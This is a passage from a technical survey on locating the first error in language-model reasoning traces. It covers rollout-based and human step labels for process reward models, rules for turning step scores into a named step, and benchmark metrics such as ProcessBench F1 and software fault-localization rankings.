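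In their example, the success rate is 0.25 after step 4, 0.5 after step 6 and 0 after step 7, so the search identifies step 7 as the first error. If the solution has eight steps and each test uses eight rollouts, the search takes 24 rollouts, compared with 64 for testing every step. Luo and colleagues also store the rollouts and search the failed ones for further errors. With the same computing budget, they produced 15 million labelled examples, compared with 200,000 from testing every step.

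*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) refines the search by choosing its starting point based on the problem's difficulty. In a sample of 22,000 wrong solutions, difficulty was strongly correlated with the position of the first error. In one example from the paper, the better starting point reduces the search from three tests to two.

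For binary search to be reliable, every prefix before the error must pass its test and every later one must fail. Luo and colleagues assume no false positives or negatives. If one test gives the wrong result, the search moves into the wrong half and cannot return. In their example, if the true success rate after step 4 is 0.25, all eight rollouts will fail about 10% of the time (0.75⁸ = 0.10). The search would then place the error at step 4 or earlier. To reduce such mistakes, they dropped problems that were too easy or too hard for the model.

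They also changed what counts as a step, allowing any run of text, and aimed to cut each solution into about 16 pieces. The piece found by the search may therefore begin or end in the middle of a sentence.

### Why future success is a poor measure of correctness

Hard labels can mark a correct step as wrong or a wrong step as correct. Suppose a step is correct, but the problem is so difficult that only 10% of rollouts from that step succeed. All eight rollouts then fail with probability 0.9⁸ = 0.43, and the correct step gets the label 0. Now suppose a step is wrong, but the completer recovers from it in 5% of rollouts. At least one of the eight succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34, and the wrong step gets the label 1. Running more rollouts makes it less likely that a correct step is labeled 0, but more likely that a wrong step is labeled 1.

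| Rollouts per step | Chance of marking the correct step wrong | Chance of marking the wrong step right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| 32 | 0.03 | 0.81 |

Soft labels don't solve this. With unlimited rollouts, they would converge to 0.10 for the correct step and 0.05 for the wrong one, but two correct steps in problems of different difficulty could also have those values.

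Another option is to require more than one successful rollout before accepting a step. With eight rollouts, requiring two successes would cut the chance of passing the wrong step to 0.06 but raise the chance of rejecting the correct one to 0.81. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8. Their PRMs got worse as the threshold rose, and they recommend accepting a step after a single success. They think the underlying problem is that rollouts train a value model, which predicts whether a solution will reach the right answer, whereas a PRM should judge the given step.

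The mistakes also accumulate along a trace. If three correct steps come before the error and each has a 10% success rate, all three receive the label 1 only 18% of the time. In the other 82%, the first 0 comes before the error.

Even perfect estimates of future success would sometimes conflict with human annotations. In the invented trace about 2ⁿ = n², a completer could easily reach 20 after the unproved claim, the abandoned guess and the false remark, and would start to fail only after the arithmetic slip in step 3. Rollouts therefore best match the "decisive error" definition that Wang, Xie and Huo used for coding agents, and they tend to miss errors that don't affect the answer.

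Comparisons with human labels give mixed results. Wang, Li and colleagues labelled 160 steps from GSM8K by hand and found that hard labels were 86% accurate with four rollouts. Accuracy fell with more rollouts, which they attributed to false positives. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the check on PRM800K's harder problems with seven different completers. The hard labels matched the human ones on only 61% to 67% of steps. A general model with 32 billion parameters did slightly worse (63%) than a mathematics model with 1.5 billion (66%), so using a larger completer does not reliably improve the labels.

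### Labels from rollouts, a critic and people

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the source of the labels matters by training the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, separately on four datasets. The first was the published Math-Shepherd data. The second and third used the same 860,000 solutions, labeled with the team's own rollouts in one and by a critic model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, in the other. The fourth was PRM800K, which has human labels. The table gives each PRM's F1 on ProcessBench, which balances accuracy on traces with and without an error.

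| Source of labels | Training samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Zhang and colleagues) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Critic model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

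Human labels gave the best average with the fewest samples. Their benefit also carried over to OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, although the labels came from PRM800K, which contains only MATH problems. This advantage would not have shown up in Best-of-N, where the PRM trained on Zhang and colleagues' own rollouts scored slightly higher.

The fairest comparison is between the critic's labels and Zhang and colleagues' own rollouts, because both were applied to the same solutions. The critic's labels gave a higher average, but rollouts did better on GSM8K, where a completer usually succeeds from a correct prefix. The other datasets differ in their problems and in the models that wrote the solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. PRM800K's human labels also give it an advantage, because ProcessBench measures agreement with human judgement.

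The two PRMs trained on rollouts failed in different ways. The one trained on Zhang and colleagues' own data reported an error in 59% of the error-free OlympiadBench traces, compared with 13% for the PRM trained on human labels. One would expect such false alarms if many correct steps in hard problems had received the label 0. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data rarely raised a false alarm, but it found the first error in only 4% of the faulty Omni-MATH traces.

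### Keeping the labels on which two methods agree

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods. They kept a solution only if the rollouts and the critic placed the first error at the same step, which left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on this smaller set did far better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the critic's labels.

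A simple calculation shows why agreement helps. Suppose rollouts identify the right step in 50% of faulty solutions and the critic in 60%, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right in 30% of cases and both are wrong in 20%. If each wrong answer is equally likely to be any of four other steps, they land on the same wrong step in 5% of cases. The filter keeps 35% of the solutions, and about 86% of those have the right label.

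The mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. A subtle error may fool the critic and also be easy for the completer to repair without comment. Filtering also removes difficult cases, as it did when Zheng and colleagues discarded traces on which their experts disagreed. This loss matters less for training data than for a benchmark, because researchers can still test the PRM on difficult traces that people have labelled.

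For their final models, Zhang and colleagues applied the filter to a larger dataset. The 7-billion-parameter PRM reached an average F1 of 73.5 and the 72-billion-parameter one 78.3. The critic that helped label the data scored 61.2 when they prompted it to find the errors itself. Even the smaller PRM did better than the critic, which suggests that the rollouts added useful information.

Hard and soft labels gave similar results on the unfiltered data, but hard labels were clearly better after filtering. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise had hidden the difference.

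### Training with noisy labels or none

Xie and colleagues try to repair rollout labels instead of discarding them. For each successful rollout, they ask a language model whether a later step explicitly corrects the step they are labelling. If so, they count the rollout as a failure for that step. In the cosine example, this would turn the one success after step 2 into a failure, so the first 0 would correctly fall on step 2. With this correction, the labels matched human labels on up to 71% of steps.

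The correction doesn't help with correct steps that were labeled 0 because every rollout went wrong later. To fix these, Xie and colleagues train a PRM, replace any label that differs from the PRM's score by more than a set amount, and train again on the revised labels. This can also reinforce the PRM's mistakes, because a confident but wrong score overwrites a correct label.

The average ProcessBench F1 rose from 30.4 with plain rollout labels to 44.3 with the corrected labels and 57.4 after the repeated training. With far less training data, the new PRM closed about 63% of the gap between plain rollout labels and Zhang and colleagues' filtered PRM, which scored 73.5. Its average is also slightly above the 56.5 from human labels in the earlier comparison, but the advantage comes from GSM8K and MATH. On OlympiadBench, it scored 44.1, against 50.7 for the PRM trained on human labels, and it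 still reported errors in about 40% of the error-free traces.

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) train a PRM without step labels or reference answers. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step and measure the probability a language model assigns to each sign. A candidate first error scores well if the model assigns high probability to a plus after every earlier step and a minus after the candidate. They score several traces together, so that earlier traces serve as examples for later ones, and train the PRM to choose high-scoring positions. Because the joint score can be misleadingly high when every trace has the same label, they had to add a correction.

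Gadetsky and colleagues' PRM, built on a 14-billion-parameter general model, averages about 48 on ProcessBench. The same general model averages about 37 when it scores each trace separately without the extra training. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that their PRM may lag behind the best supervised ones at locating errors. Its training signal comes entirely from one model's judgements, so the PRM is likely to miss any error that this model consistently accepts.

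### When a faulty step still leads to the right answer

Software engineers call it coincidental correctness when a test executes a faulty line and still passes. The test a = 270 in the four-line cosine program is an example. The equivalent in reasoning is a wrong step that still leads to the right answer. Zheng and colleagues found this to be common on hard problems.

The lucky pass at a = 270 only lowers line 3's Tarantula score from 1.00 to 0.75, so the line still ranks first. Hard rollout labels are much less robust to luck, because one lucky rollout out of eight is enough to label the step correct, just as a single passing test is enough to rule out a line in the simpler localization methods.

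This strict rule was still the best threshold in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, probably because a failed rollout is weaker evidence than a failed test. In a program with one fault, every failing test must execute that fault. A completer, however, writes new steps each time, so a rollout can fail because of a new mistake even when the prefix is correct.

PRMs can inherit this weakness from their labels. Zhang and colleagues looked separately at the ProcessBench traces that have a correct answer but a faulty step. Averaged over the four problem sets, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data found the error in 3.8% of these traces, the PRM trained on human labels in 38.2%, and the 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on filtered data in 53.9%. Xie and colleagues' correction would catch only some of the misleading rollouts behind such results, because two mistakes can cancel out without either being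 explicitly corrected.

### Ranking an agent's actions across repeated runs

Rollouts start from a point inside a trace, but spectrum analysis of AI agents compares whole runs. FAMAS, the method presented in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, reruns a failed task 20 times and ranks the actions of the original run. Its base formula, Kulczynski2, is

½ × (f / F + f / (f + p))

where f and p are the numbers of failed and successful runs that contain the action, and F is the number of failed runs. FAMAS raises the score of an action that occurs repeatedly in the original run or accounts for much of what its agent does.

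On 184 failures labelled by experts, FAMAS ranked the responsible action first in 29.4% of cases, compared with 21.7% for Ochiai, 14.4% for random choice and 2.2% for Tarantula. When every rerun fails, Tarantula can't distinguish between the actions in the original run because it gives each one a score of 1, and the evaluation counts a tie for first place as a miss. Ochiai's score then reduces to √(f / F), where f / F is the share of failed runs that contain the action, so it ranks actions by how often they recur in failed runs.

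FAMAS's advantage over prompting a language model depended on the type of system. On 58 long logs from a hand-built system, FAMAS was right in 41.4% of cases, compared with 8.8% for the best prompting method. On 126 shorter logs, it was right in 23.8%, slightly below GPT-4o's 25.5% when the prompt included the correct answer to the task. FAMAS is slow, averaging about 105 minutes per failure, mostly to rerun the tasks and convert the logs. With five reruns, it found an average of 46 of the 184 responsible actions, compared with 54 with the full 20.

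SkillMorph, from *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (October 2026), uses a similar ranking to improve agent skills, packages of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a type of task. It runs each task three times before applying its Ochiai-based formula. When an agent recovers from an error in a successful run, SkillMorph counts that run as evidence against the action that caused the error. This directly addresses coincidental correctness, but it relies on a language model to recognize the error from the surrounding steps.

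Suppose one run fails and two succeed, and all three contain both a harmless file-reading action and a faulty database action. Ordinary Ochiai gives each action a score of 1 / √(1 × 3) = 0.58. If the agent had to recover from the database action in one of the successful runs, SkillMorph counts that run as evidence of failure too, making two. The database action then scores 2 / √(2 × 3) = 0.82 and the file-reading action 1 / √(2 × 3) = 0.41.

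SkillMorph then traces the highest-ranked actions to passages in the skills and rewrites those passages. On unseen software tasks, the share of successful runs rose from 75.4% to 92.2%. With one run per task instead of three, it reached 87.7%, so the repeated runs seem to help. However, the experiments measure success after the rewriting and don't test whether the highest-ranked actions were at fault.

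### What reruns establish about a single trace

Rollouts are most informative about a step when researchers compare the prefixes just before and just after it. Suppose six of eight rollouts succeed before the step and none of eight after it. If both prefixes had the same chance of success, all six successes would come from the earlier one only about 0.35% of the time, so the step has almost certainly made the right answer harder for this completer to reach. If only one rollout succeeds before the step and none after it, the comparison provides almost no evidence, because a single success would come from the earlier prefix half the time even if the step made no difference.

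Even a clear drop doesn't prove that the step is false, because a true step can lead into a long calculation that the completer usually gets wrong. A false remark that isn't used later may cause no drop at all. Someone still has to read the step to find out whether it is false.

Rerunning the whole task gives evidence about what the system tends to do, but a particular failure may have a cause that rarely recurs. Suppose an agent makes an arithmetic slip that ruins the original run. Of 20 reruns, ten fail for other reasons and ten succeed, and none repeats the slip. The slip's Ochiai score is 1 / √(11 × 1) = 0.30. A harmless planning action that occurs in all 21 runs scores 11 / √(11 × 21) = 0.72 and ranks above the real cause. This is acceptable for SkillMorph, which is meant to find recurring problems that better instructions could prevent, but it is a localization error when the goal is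 to find what went wrong in the original run.

Rollout labels are therefore a poor answer key for testing PRMs, because they disagree with human labels too often and a PRM trained on rollouts could score well by reproducing the same mistakes. They could still help check human labels. If the success rate drops sharply at a step that the annotators accepted, or stays high after the step they marked as the first error, an expert could recheck the trace.

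## Turning step scores into a named step

ProcessBench labels each trace with a single step, but a PRM returns a score for each step. To compare the two, researchers need a rule that turns the scores into one step or "no error". The rule is separate from the PRM, and different rules can give different steps for the same scores.

### Four rules applied to the same scores

Suppose a PRM gives the cosine trace, whose first error is step 2, the scores 0.97, 0.93, 0.58, 0.41 and 0.30.

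| Rule | Step picked | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First score below a threshold of 0.5 | 3 | 0.41 is the first score under 0.5 |
| Lowest score | 4 | 0.30 is the minimum |
| Largest drop | 2 | The score falls by 0.35, from 0.93 to 0.58 |
| Most probable position of the first error | 2 | Its probability is about 0.38 |

The threshold rule returns "no error" if every score is high enough, but its answer depends heavily on the threshold. For these scores, any threshold between 0.58 and 0.93 picks the right step, while 0.4 picks step 4 and 0.2 gives "no error".

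Choosing the step with the lowest score or the largest drop in score always selects a step, even in a sound trace, so both methods need a second rule for "no error". Choosing the lowest score also works poorly for a PRM that judges whole prefixes. Such a PRM should give scores close to 0 from the first error onwards, so tiny differences between those scores determine which step is lowest.

The most probable position takes more calculation. If each score r is the chance that a step is right given that the earlier ones are, the chance that the first error is at step j is

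P(j) = (1 − r_j) × r_0 × r_1 × … × r_(j−1)

For step 2, this is 0.42 × 0.97 × 0.93 = 0.38. The chance of "no error" is the product of all five scores, about 0.06.

If each score is instead the chance that *all* the steps so far are right, multiplying the scores counts the same possible errors more than once. The chance that the first error is at a given step is the previous step's score minus that step's score, using 1 as the previous score for the first step.

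| First error | Scores judge each step, given sound earlier steps | Scores judge the whole prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Step 1 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Step 2 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Step 3 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Step 4 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| None | 0.06 | 0.30 |

Step 2 is the most likely first error either way, but the chance of a sound trace rises from 6% to 30%. In the right-hand column, the largest drop marks the most probable position of the first error, and a threshold of 0.5 finds the median position. The most probable position is better if only an exact match counts, and the median is better for minimizing the average distance from the true position. This interpretation fails if a score rises from one step to the next, since the chance that every step so far is right cannot increase as the trace gets longer.

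The position formula has a weakness too, because it can pick a step that scored no lower than the others. If a PRM gives every step of a 12-step trace a score of 0.85, the chance of "no error" is 0.85¹² = 0.14 and the chance of an error at step 0 is 0.15, so the formula picks step 0. A threshold of 0.5 would give "no error".

Good best-of-N results don't show that the scores are on the right scale for naming a step. Squaring every score wouldn't change which solution is chosen, whether one multiplies the scores or takes the minimum. But the scores for the cosine trace would become 0.94, 0.86, 0.34, 0.17 and 0.09, and a threshold of 0.5 would now pick step 2. Taking square roots wouldn't change the chosen solution either, but all five scores would be above 0.5, so the same threshold would give "no error".

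### How researchers choose the threshold

Many PRMs are classifiers that label each step correct or incorrect, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. Zheng and colleagues used these labels directly for most of the PRMs they tested. Two PRMs from the AI developer Skywork output scores instead, so the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on GSM8K and applied it to all four problem sets.

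Jia and colleagues instead tuned thresholds on the MATH part of ProcessBench, and the best value varied with the training method and the underlying model. For OmegaPRM, the binary-search method of Luo and colleagues, the best threshold was 0.4 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.2 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. For ImplicitPRM, which learns from final answers, it was 0.5 with the Qwen model and 0.4 with the Llama model. A threshold that works for one PRM may therefore be wrong for another, even if both were trained by the same method.

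Tuning on part of the test set also inflates the score on that part. Skywork-PRM-7B's F1 of 70.8 on GSM8K is the highest that tuning could produce. Its average F1 over all four sets is 14.4 points lower than that of the PRM Zheng and colleagues trained on human labels, and the gap grows to 20 points when GSM8K is excluded.

The larger problem is that a threshold tuned on easier problems can work much less well on harder ones. In *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), Skywork-PRM-7B, with its threshold tuned on GSM8K, accepted 82.9% of the error-free GSM8K traces but only 31.9% of the error-free OlympiadBench traces. The share of faulty traces in which it found the first error fell from 61.8% to 17.9%.

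Longer traces explain only a little of this. Sound traces average 5.1 steps in GSM8K and 8.7 in OlympiadBench, and each extra step adds another chance of a false alarm. If false alarms were independent, the GSM8K result would imply a rate of about 3.6% per step. At that rate, the PRM would still accept about 73% of the sound OlympiadBench traces. It accepts only 31.9%, which would imply a rate of about 12% per step.

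A lower threshold would have prevented some of these false alarms. It might also have helped on faulty traces, where a false alarm before the first error counts as a wrong location. But if the PRM can't tell sound steps from faulty ones on hard problems, no threshold will help. Researchers could test which explanation is right by also reporting the best F1 with a threshold tuned separately on each problem set. A large improvement would mean that the scores still separate sound steps from faulty ones, but on a shifted scale.

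### Training a PRM to locate the first error

The position formula can also be used to train a PRM. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) train a PRM to output h(t), the chance that step t is wrong given that the earlier steps were right, which is 1 − r in the formula above. For each failed solution, the training loss includes the term −log P(z), where z is the labelled first error. For the cosine trace, this term is −log 0.38 = 0.97. Training can reduce it by lowering the score of step 2 or by raising the scores of steps 0 and 1.

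Expanding −log P(z) gives the usual cross-entropy loss, summed over the steps up to the first error. An ordinary PRM whose labels stop at the first error therefore already learns to predict that error's position. Zhang, Shan and colleagues mainly add a term that raises the total predicted chance of an error somewhere in a failed solution.

They also differ from most annotators in defining a wrong step as one after which the solution can no longer reach the right answer. Their main experiments use the PRM to choose solutions, guide search and supply rewards, so the results don't directly measure localization. The results do suggest that location labels help with choosing solutions. Without the −log P(z) term, best-of-128 accuracy on MATH problems fell from 56.6% to 38.2%.

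The unsupervised PRM of Gadetsky and colleagues uses the same formula, with "no error" as an extra position. The untrained language model they compared it with also uses this formula, so the PRM's higher F1 probably comes from the training rather than the formula.

Jia and colleagues' PRM has to learn the error's location from final answers alone. They treat a trace as wrong if any of its prefixes is wrong, so they tried using the highest error probability among the prefixes as the prediction for the whole trace. The PRM soon made meaningful predictions only for the last prefix. Because that prefix contains the entire solution, the PRM could predict the outcome without learning where the error was.

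They replaced the maximum with a weighted average, in which prefixes with higher error probabilities count for more:

trace prediction = Σ w_t p_t, where w_t = e^(p_t/α) / Σ e^(p_j/α)

Here p_t is the error probability of prefix t, and α controls how evenly weight is spread across prefixes. The cosine scores correspond to error probabilities of 0.03, 0.07, 0.42, 0.59 and 0.70. Their plain average is 0.36 and their maximum is 0.70. With α = 1, the trace prediction is 0.43. The prefix ending at step 2 has a weight of 0.20, so it also receives part of the training signal. With α = 0.1, the prediction is 0.66 and that weight falls to 0.04.

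This can reveal where the error is because correct prefixes occur in both successful and failed solutions, while prefixes with an error occur mostly in failed ones. Scoring a correct prefix as wrong lowers the loss on failed solutions but raises it on successful ones. Tarantula uses similar evidence by comparing how often a line runs in failing and passing tests, although a PRM has to generalize across prefixes with different wording.

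Jia and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest for the correct prefix labels if α is small enough, under an assumption that limits how much more often a sound prefix can occur in failed solutions than in successful ones. They used α = 1, which they chose on the MATH part of ProcessBench, but a separate experiment on human-labelled data favoured 0.2. With the 7-billion-parameter model, their method had an average F1 of 40.2, compared with 38.1 for the next-best method they trained, although that method did better on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Learning from final answers alone seems to provide some information about where the first error is, but much less than human step labels do.

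These methods all look for a single point at which a solution goes wrong. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, object that later steps may correct the error. Their PRM estimates two probabilities for each step: that it breaks valid reasoning, and that it repairs invalid reasoning. The chance that the reasoning is valid after a step is

v_t = v_(t−1) × (1 − break) + (1 − v_(t−1)) × repair

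Suppose this chance drops from 0.90 to 0.27 when a solver makes a mistake. If the next step has a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.80, the chance rises to 0.84. A threshold of 0.5 would still pick the repaired mistake. That choice is right if the first error is the earliest false claim, as Yeadon and colleagues define it, but wrong if only an error that causes the failure counts. On ProcessBench, allowing repairs raised the average F1 from 64.5 to 65.8.

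### Using later steps to judge earlier ones

GPRM, the PRM that Zhang, Jiao and colleagues published in November 2026, evaluates each step using the problem, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, and all the later steps. It writes an analysis of whether the step agrees with what came before, whether later steps make reasonable use of it, whether it is valid in itself, and whether it still helps solve the problem. The analysis ends with a verdict of correct or incorrect. The first step marked incorrect is the predicted first error, so there is no numerical threshold to choose.

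In one comparison, a version without access to later steps located the first error in 49.2% of cases, picked the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error in 13.2%. With access to later steps, the share of wrong picks fell to 15.7%. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues attribute most of this to exploratory steps that look like errors until the solver uses them.

Before its final round of training, the 4-billion-parameter version had an average ProcessBench F1 of 72.3. Removing the later steps lowered this to 56.3, and removing the earlier verdicts lowered it to 61.1. The training was the same in both cases, so part of the loss may come from giving the PRM input that lacked information it was trained with. Removing both gave 57.0, about the same as removing only the later steps, so the two effects are not additive.

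When the trace is already complete, including the later steps increased the amount of text GPRM processed and wrote by only 9.6%, and the time per problem from 12.5 to 17.8 seconds. During a search for a solution, however, the later steps don't exist yet. Completing every candidate so that GPRM could judge its next step increased the amount of text by 71.7%. GPRM thus locates errors in hindsight, which doesn't show how well a PRM could catch them as the solver makes them.

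### Asking a critic model for the step

A critic model can skip the scores and name a step directly. Among the critics that Zheng and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, reached an average F1 of 87.9, and the open model QwQ-32B-Preview reached 71.5. The best PRM they tested reached 56.5. The difference was greatest on hard problems. From GSM8K to the harder Omni-MATH, o1-mini's F1 fell from 93.2 to 82.4, while Skywork-PRM-7B's fell from 70.8 to 21.0. But the critics could reason at length before answering, whereas these PRMs scored the trace in one pass, so the comparison is weak evidence about which is better with the same amount of compute.

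Critics still differ in how readily they report an error. On OlympiadBench, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and QwQ-32B-Preview had similar F1 scores, 54.6 and 57.8, but Qwen accepted 92.6% of the sound traces and QwQ only 54.6%. QwQ found the first error in 61.4% of the faulty traces, compared with 38.7% for Qwen. Users can change this balance in a PRM by moving the threshold, but with a critic they have to change the prompt or how they combine several answers.

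Zheng and colleagues ran each open model eight times per trace and took a majority vote. If four answers are step 2, two are step 3, one is step 4 and one is "no error", the result is step 2, and each position's share of the answers is a rough estimate of its probability. They used only one answer per trace from each of GPT-4o and o1-mini, so the open models had an advantage that isn't visible in the scores alone.

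### What a localization result needs to include

To reproduce a result, another researcher needs the PRM and the rule that turns its scores into a named step. They need to know the threshold, which traces were used to choose it, how ties are handled and when the rule returns "no error". They also need to know whether each score measures the correctness of a single step, the correctness of the whole prefix or the chance of eventual success, since the position formula gives different probabilities in each case. For a critic, they need the prompt, the sampling settings and the number of votes instead of a threshold.

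Researchers should choose the threshold using traces outside the test set, ideally of similar difficulty. If they tune it on one part of a benchmark, they should leave that part out of the average. They should also report accuracy on sound and faulty traces separately, because two models with the same F1 can make opposite mistakes, one flagging errors in sound traces and the other missing errors in faulty ones.

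Publishing the raw scores would be even better, because anyone could then try other thresholds and rules, or rank the steps instead of picking one, without running the PRM again. All of ProcessBench comes to only about 26,000 scores per PRM.

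## Measuring localization: exact match, rank and chance

ProcessBench counts an answer as right only if it matches the label exactly. For the cosine trace, "step 2" is right, while "step 1", "step 3" and "no error" are equally wrong. Overall accuracy would be misleading because a model that always answered "no error" would be right on 35% of the traces.

### How ProcessBench combines two accuracies

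Zheng and colleagues therefore calculate two accuracies. E is the share of faulty traces in which the model names the exact first error, and C is the share of error-free traces in which it answers "no error". Their F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2EC / (E + C)

A model that always answers "no error" has an E of 0, and a model that always names a step has a C of 0, so both have an F1 of 0. (In most other work, F1 combines precision and recall instead.)

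Zhang, Jiao and colleagues list an E of 29.8% and a C of 86.1% on Omni-MATH for the PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on human labels. The F1 is 2 × 29.8 × 86.1 / (29.8 + 86.1) = 44.3. A plain average would be 58.0, but the harmonic mean is closer to the lower number, so accepting most sound traces doesn't make up for missing most errors.

Readers can check the F1 if E and C are published. For Skywork-PRM-7B on MATH, the same table lists an E of 43.8%, a C of 62.2% and an F1 of 53.6, but those accuracies give an F1 of 51.4. Zheng and colleagues originally reported a C of 69.2%, which gives 53.6, so the 62.2% is probably a copying mistake.

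The headline number is the average F1 over the four problem sets. GSM8K supplies 12% of the traces but gets a quarter of the weight in this average, so a few dozen easy traces can change it noticeably.

### Scoring every step

Other benchmarks score a model's verdict on every step. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, test PRMs and critics on 6,500 medical questions. Each question has one correct solution and one into which language models planted errors, which physicians then reviewed. The main measure, PRMScore, comes from an earlier benchmark called PRMBench:

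PRMScore = ½ F1_err + ½ F1_cor

F1_err is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged steps that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong steps that the model flags). F1_cor is the same calculation for correct steps.

Med-PRM-Reward, a PRM for medical reasoning, flags 83.8% of the wrong steps but accepts only 39.9% of the correct ones. The published scores imply that about 37 of every 100 steps in the faulty solutions are wrong. Of those 100, the PRM flags about 31 wrong steps and 38 correct ones, so more than half of its flags are false alarms. F1_err is about 0.58 and F1_cor about 0.53, which is consistent with its reported PRMScore of 56.1.

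A score of 56.1 on this test is about 7 points above chance, since tossing a coin for each step would score about 49. A PRM that accepts every step scores 38.5. The critic QwQ-32B scores 39.0, below chance, because it rejects most correct steps.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues also report how often a model flags the labelled first error. QwQ-32B flags it in 89.9% of the faulty solutions. This measure ignores flags on earlier steps, so a model that flagged every step would score 100%. A stricter version requires the first flag to fall on the first error.

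The difference can be large. The first error is at step 3.2 on average, counting from 1, so about two correct steps come before it. QwQ-32B accepts 15.9% of correct steps and flags the first error in 89.9% of solutions. If its mistakes were independent, it would accept both earlier steps and then flag the error in only about 2% of solutions (0.159² × 0.899). For Med-PRM-Reward, which flags the first error in 65.8% of solutions, the same estimate is about 10%. The estimate is rough, since it gives 84% for the 8-billion-parameter PRM that Zheng, Wang and colleagues trained, while the measured strict rate is 89.0%.

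Flagging more wrong steps doesn't necessarily improve localization. A 4-billion-parameter version of the PRM flags 83.0% of wrong steps, compared with 75.7% for the larger version. The two have almost the same PRMScore, but the smaller one raises a false alarm in 6.0% of error-free solutions, versus 2.0% for the larger one, and its strict first-error rate is slightly lower, at 87.4%.

Whether missed errors or false alarms matter more depends on how the reward model is used. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, compare two models with similar PRMScores on PRMBench. Qwen-PRM-7B accepts 95.4% of correct steps but flags only 30.7% of wrong ones, while GPT-4o accepts 82.9% and flags 58.2%. They argue that accepting bad reasoning is the worse mistake in best-of-N. If a share p of the candidates is correct and the reward model accepts every correct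 candidate and a share a of the wrong ones, accuracy approaches p / (p + (1 − p)a) as the number of candidates grows. With p = 0.5 and a = 0.3, accuracy can't exceed 77%. If the model instead rejects some correct candidates, best-of-N only needs more candidates. For someone reading flagged steps, though, each false alarm wastes time.

### How software engineers score a ranked list

Fault localization tools return a ranked list of n lines of code, so engineers measure the rank r of the faulty line, counting from 1 at the top.

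| Measure | Value for one fault | Summary over many faults |
|---|---|---|
| Top-N | 1 if r ≤ N, otherwise 0 | Share or number of faults |
| EXAM score | r / n | Mean |
| First rank | r for the highest-ranked faulty line | Mean |
| Wasted effort | r − 1, the sound lines inspected first | Mean or median |
| Average precision | (1/m) × Σ i / r_i, for m faulty lines at ranks r_1 to r_m | Mean (mean average precision) |

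*Learning Test-Mutant Relationship for Accurate Fault Localisation* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2023) uses Top-N, wasted effort and mean average precision. Average precision is the only measure in the table that accounts for every faulty line. If a program has two faulty lines, at ranks 2 and 5, its average precision is ½ × (1/2 + 2/5) = 0.45. With a single faulty line at rank r, it is 1/r.

The EXAM score has two common versions, r / n and (r − 1) / (n − 1). *Improving Debugging in Verification-Aware Languages Through Automated Fault Localization* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) uses the second, which runs from 0 for a fault ranked first to 1 for a fault ranked last. Random order averages 0.5 on this version and slightly more on r / n, so a paper should state which one it uses.

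Ties also need a rule, because lines that always run together get the same score. With only the test a = 568, all four lines of the cosine program tie. The faulty line's rank could be 1, 4 or anything between. Kim and colleagues take the worst rank, 4. Zou, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations*, take the rank to expect if the tied lines appear in random order. Suppose t lines tie, starting at rank P, and f of them are faulty. Their formula adds up the possible positions of the first faulty line, and it simplifies to

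expected rank = P − 1 + (t + 1) / (f + 1)

For the cosine program, this is 0 + 5/2 = 2.5. If two of the four lines were faulty, it would be 5/3, or about 1.7, because the programmer would be likely to reach one of them sooner. The average rank of the tied lines would be 2.5 in both cases.

Some tools list only a few lines and may leave out the faulty one. Silva and colleagues then assume that the programmer checks the listed lines first and the rest in random order. This rule also works for a critic model that names a single step. If it names the wrong step in a five-step trace, the reader wastes one inspection on that step and an average of 1.5 more on the other four before finding the error. Silva and colleagues' version of the EXAM score is then 2.5 / 4 = 0.63, compared with 0 for a right answer.

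### From percentages to absolute ranks

Few programmers would read 82 correct lines to reach a fault at rank 83, even though that rank is in the top 1.9% of a 4,408-line program and its EXAM score looks excellent. Zou and colleagues estimate that a developer looks at the first five or ten suggestions and that an automatic repair tool uses about the first 200. Lower ranks are irrelevant in practice, but they dominate the average EXAM score.

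They compared several techniques on 357 real faults from five Java projects. The results show how much the choice of measure matters.

| Technique | Faults ranked first | Faults in the top 10 | Mean EXAM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ochiai | 16 | 156 | 0.033 |
| Metallaxis | 23 | 129 | 0.118 |
| MUSE | 24 | 68 | 0.304 |
| BugLocator | 0 | 3 | 0.212 |

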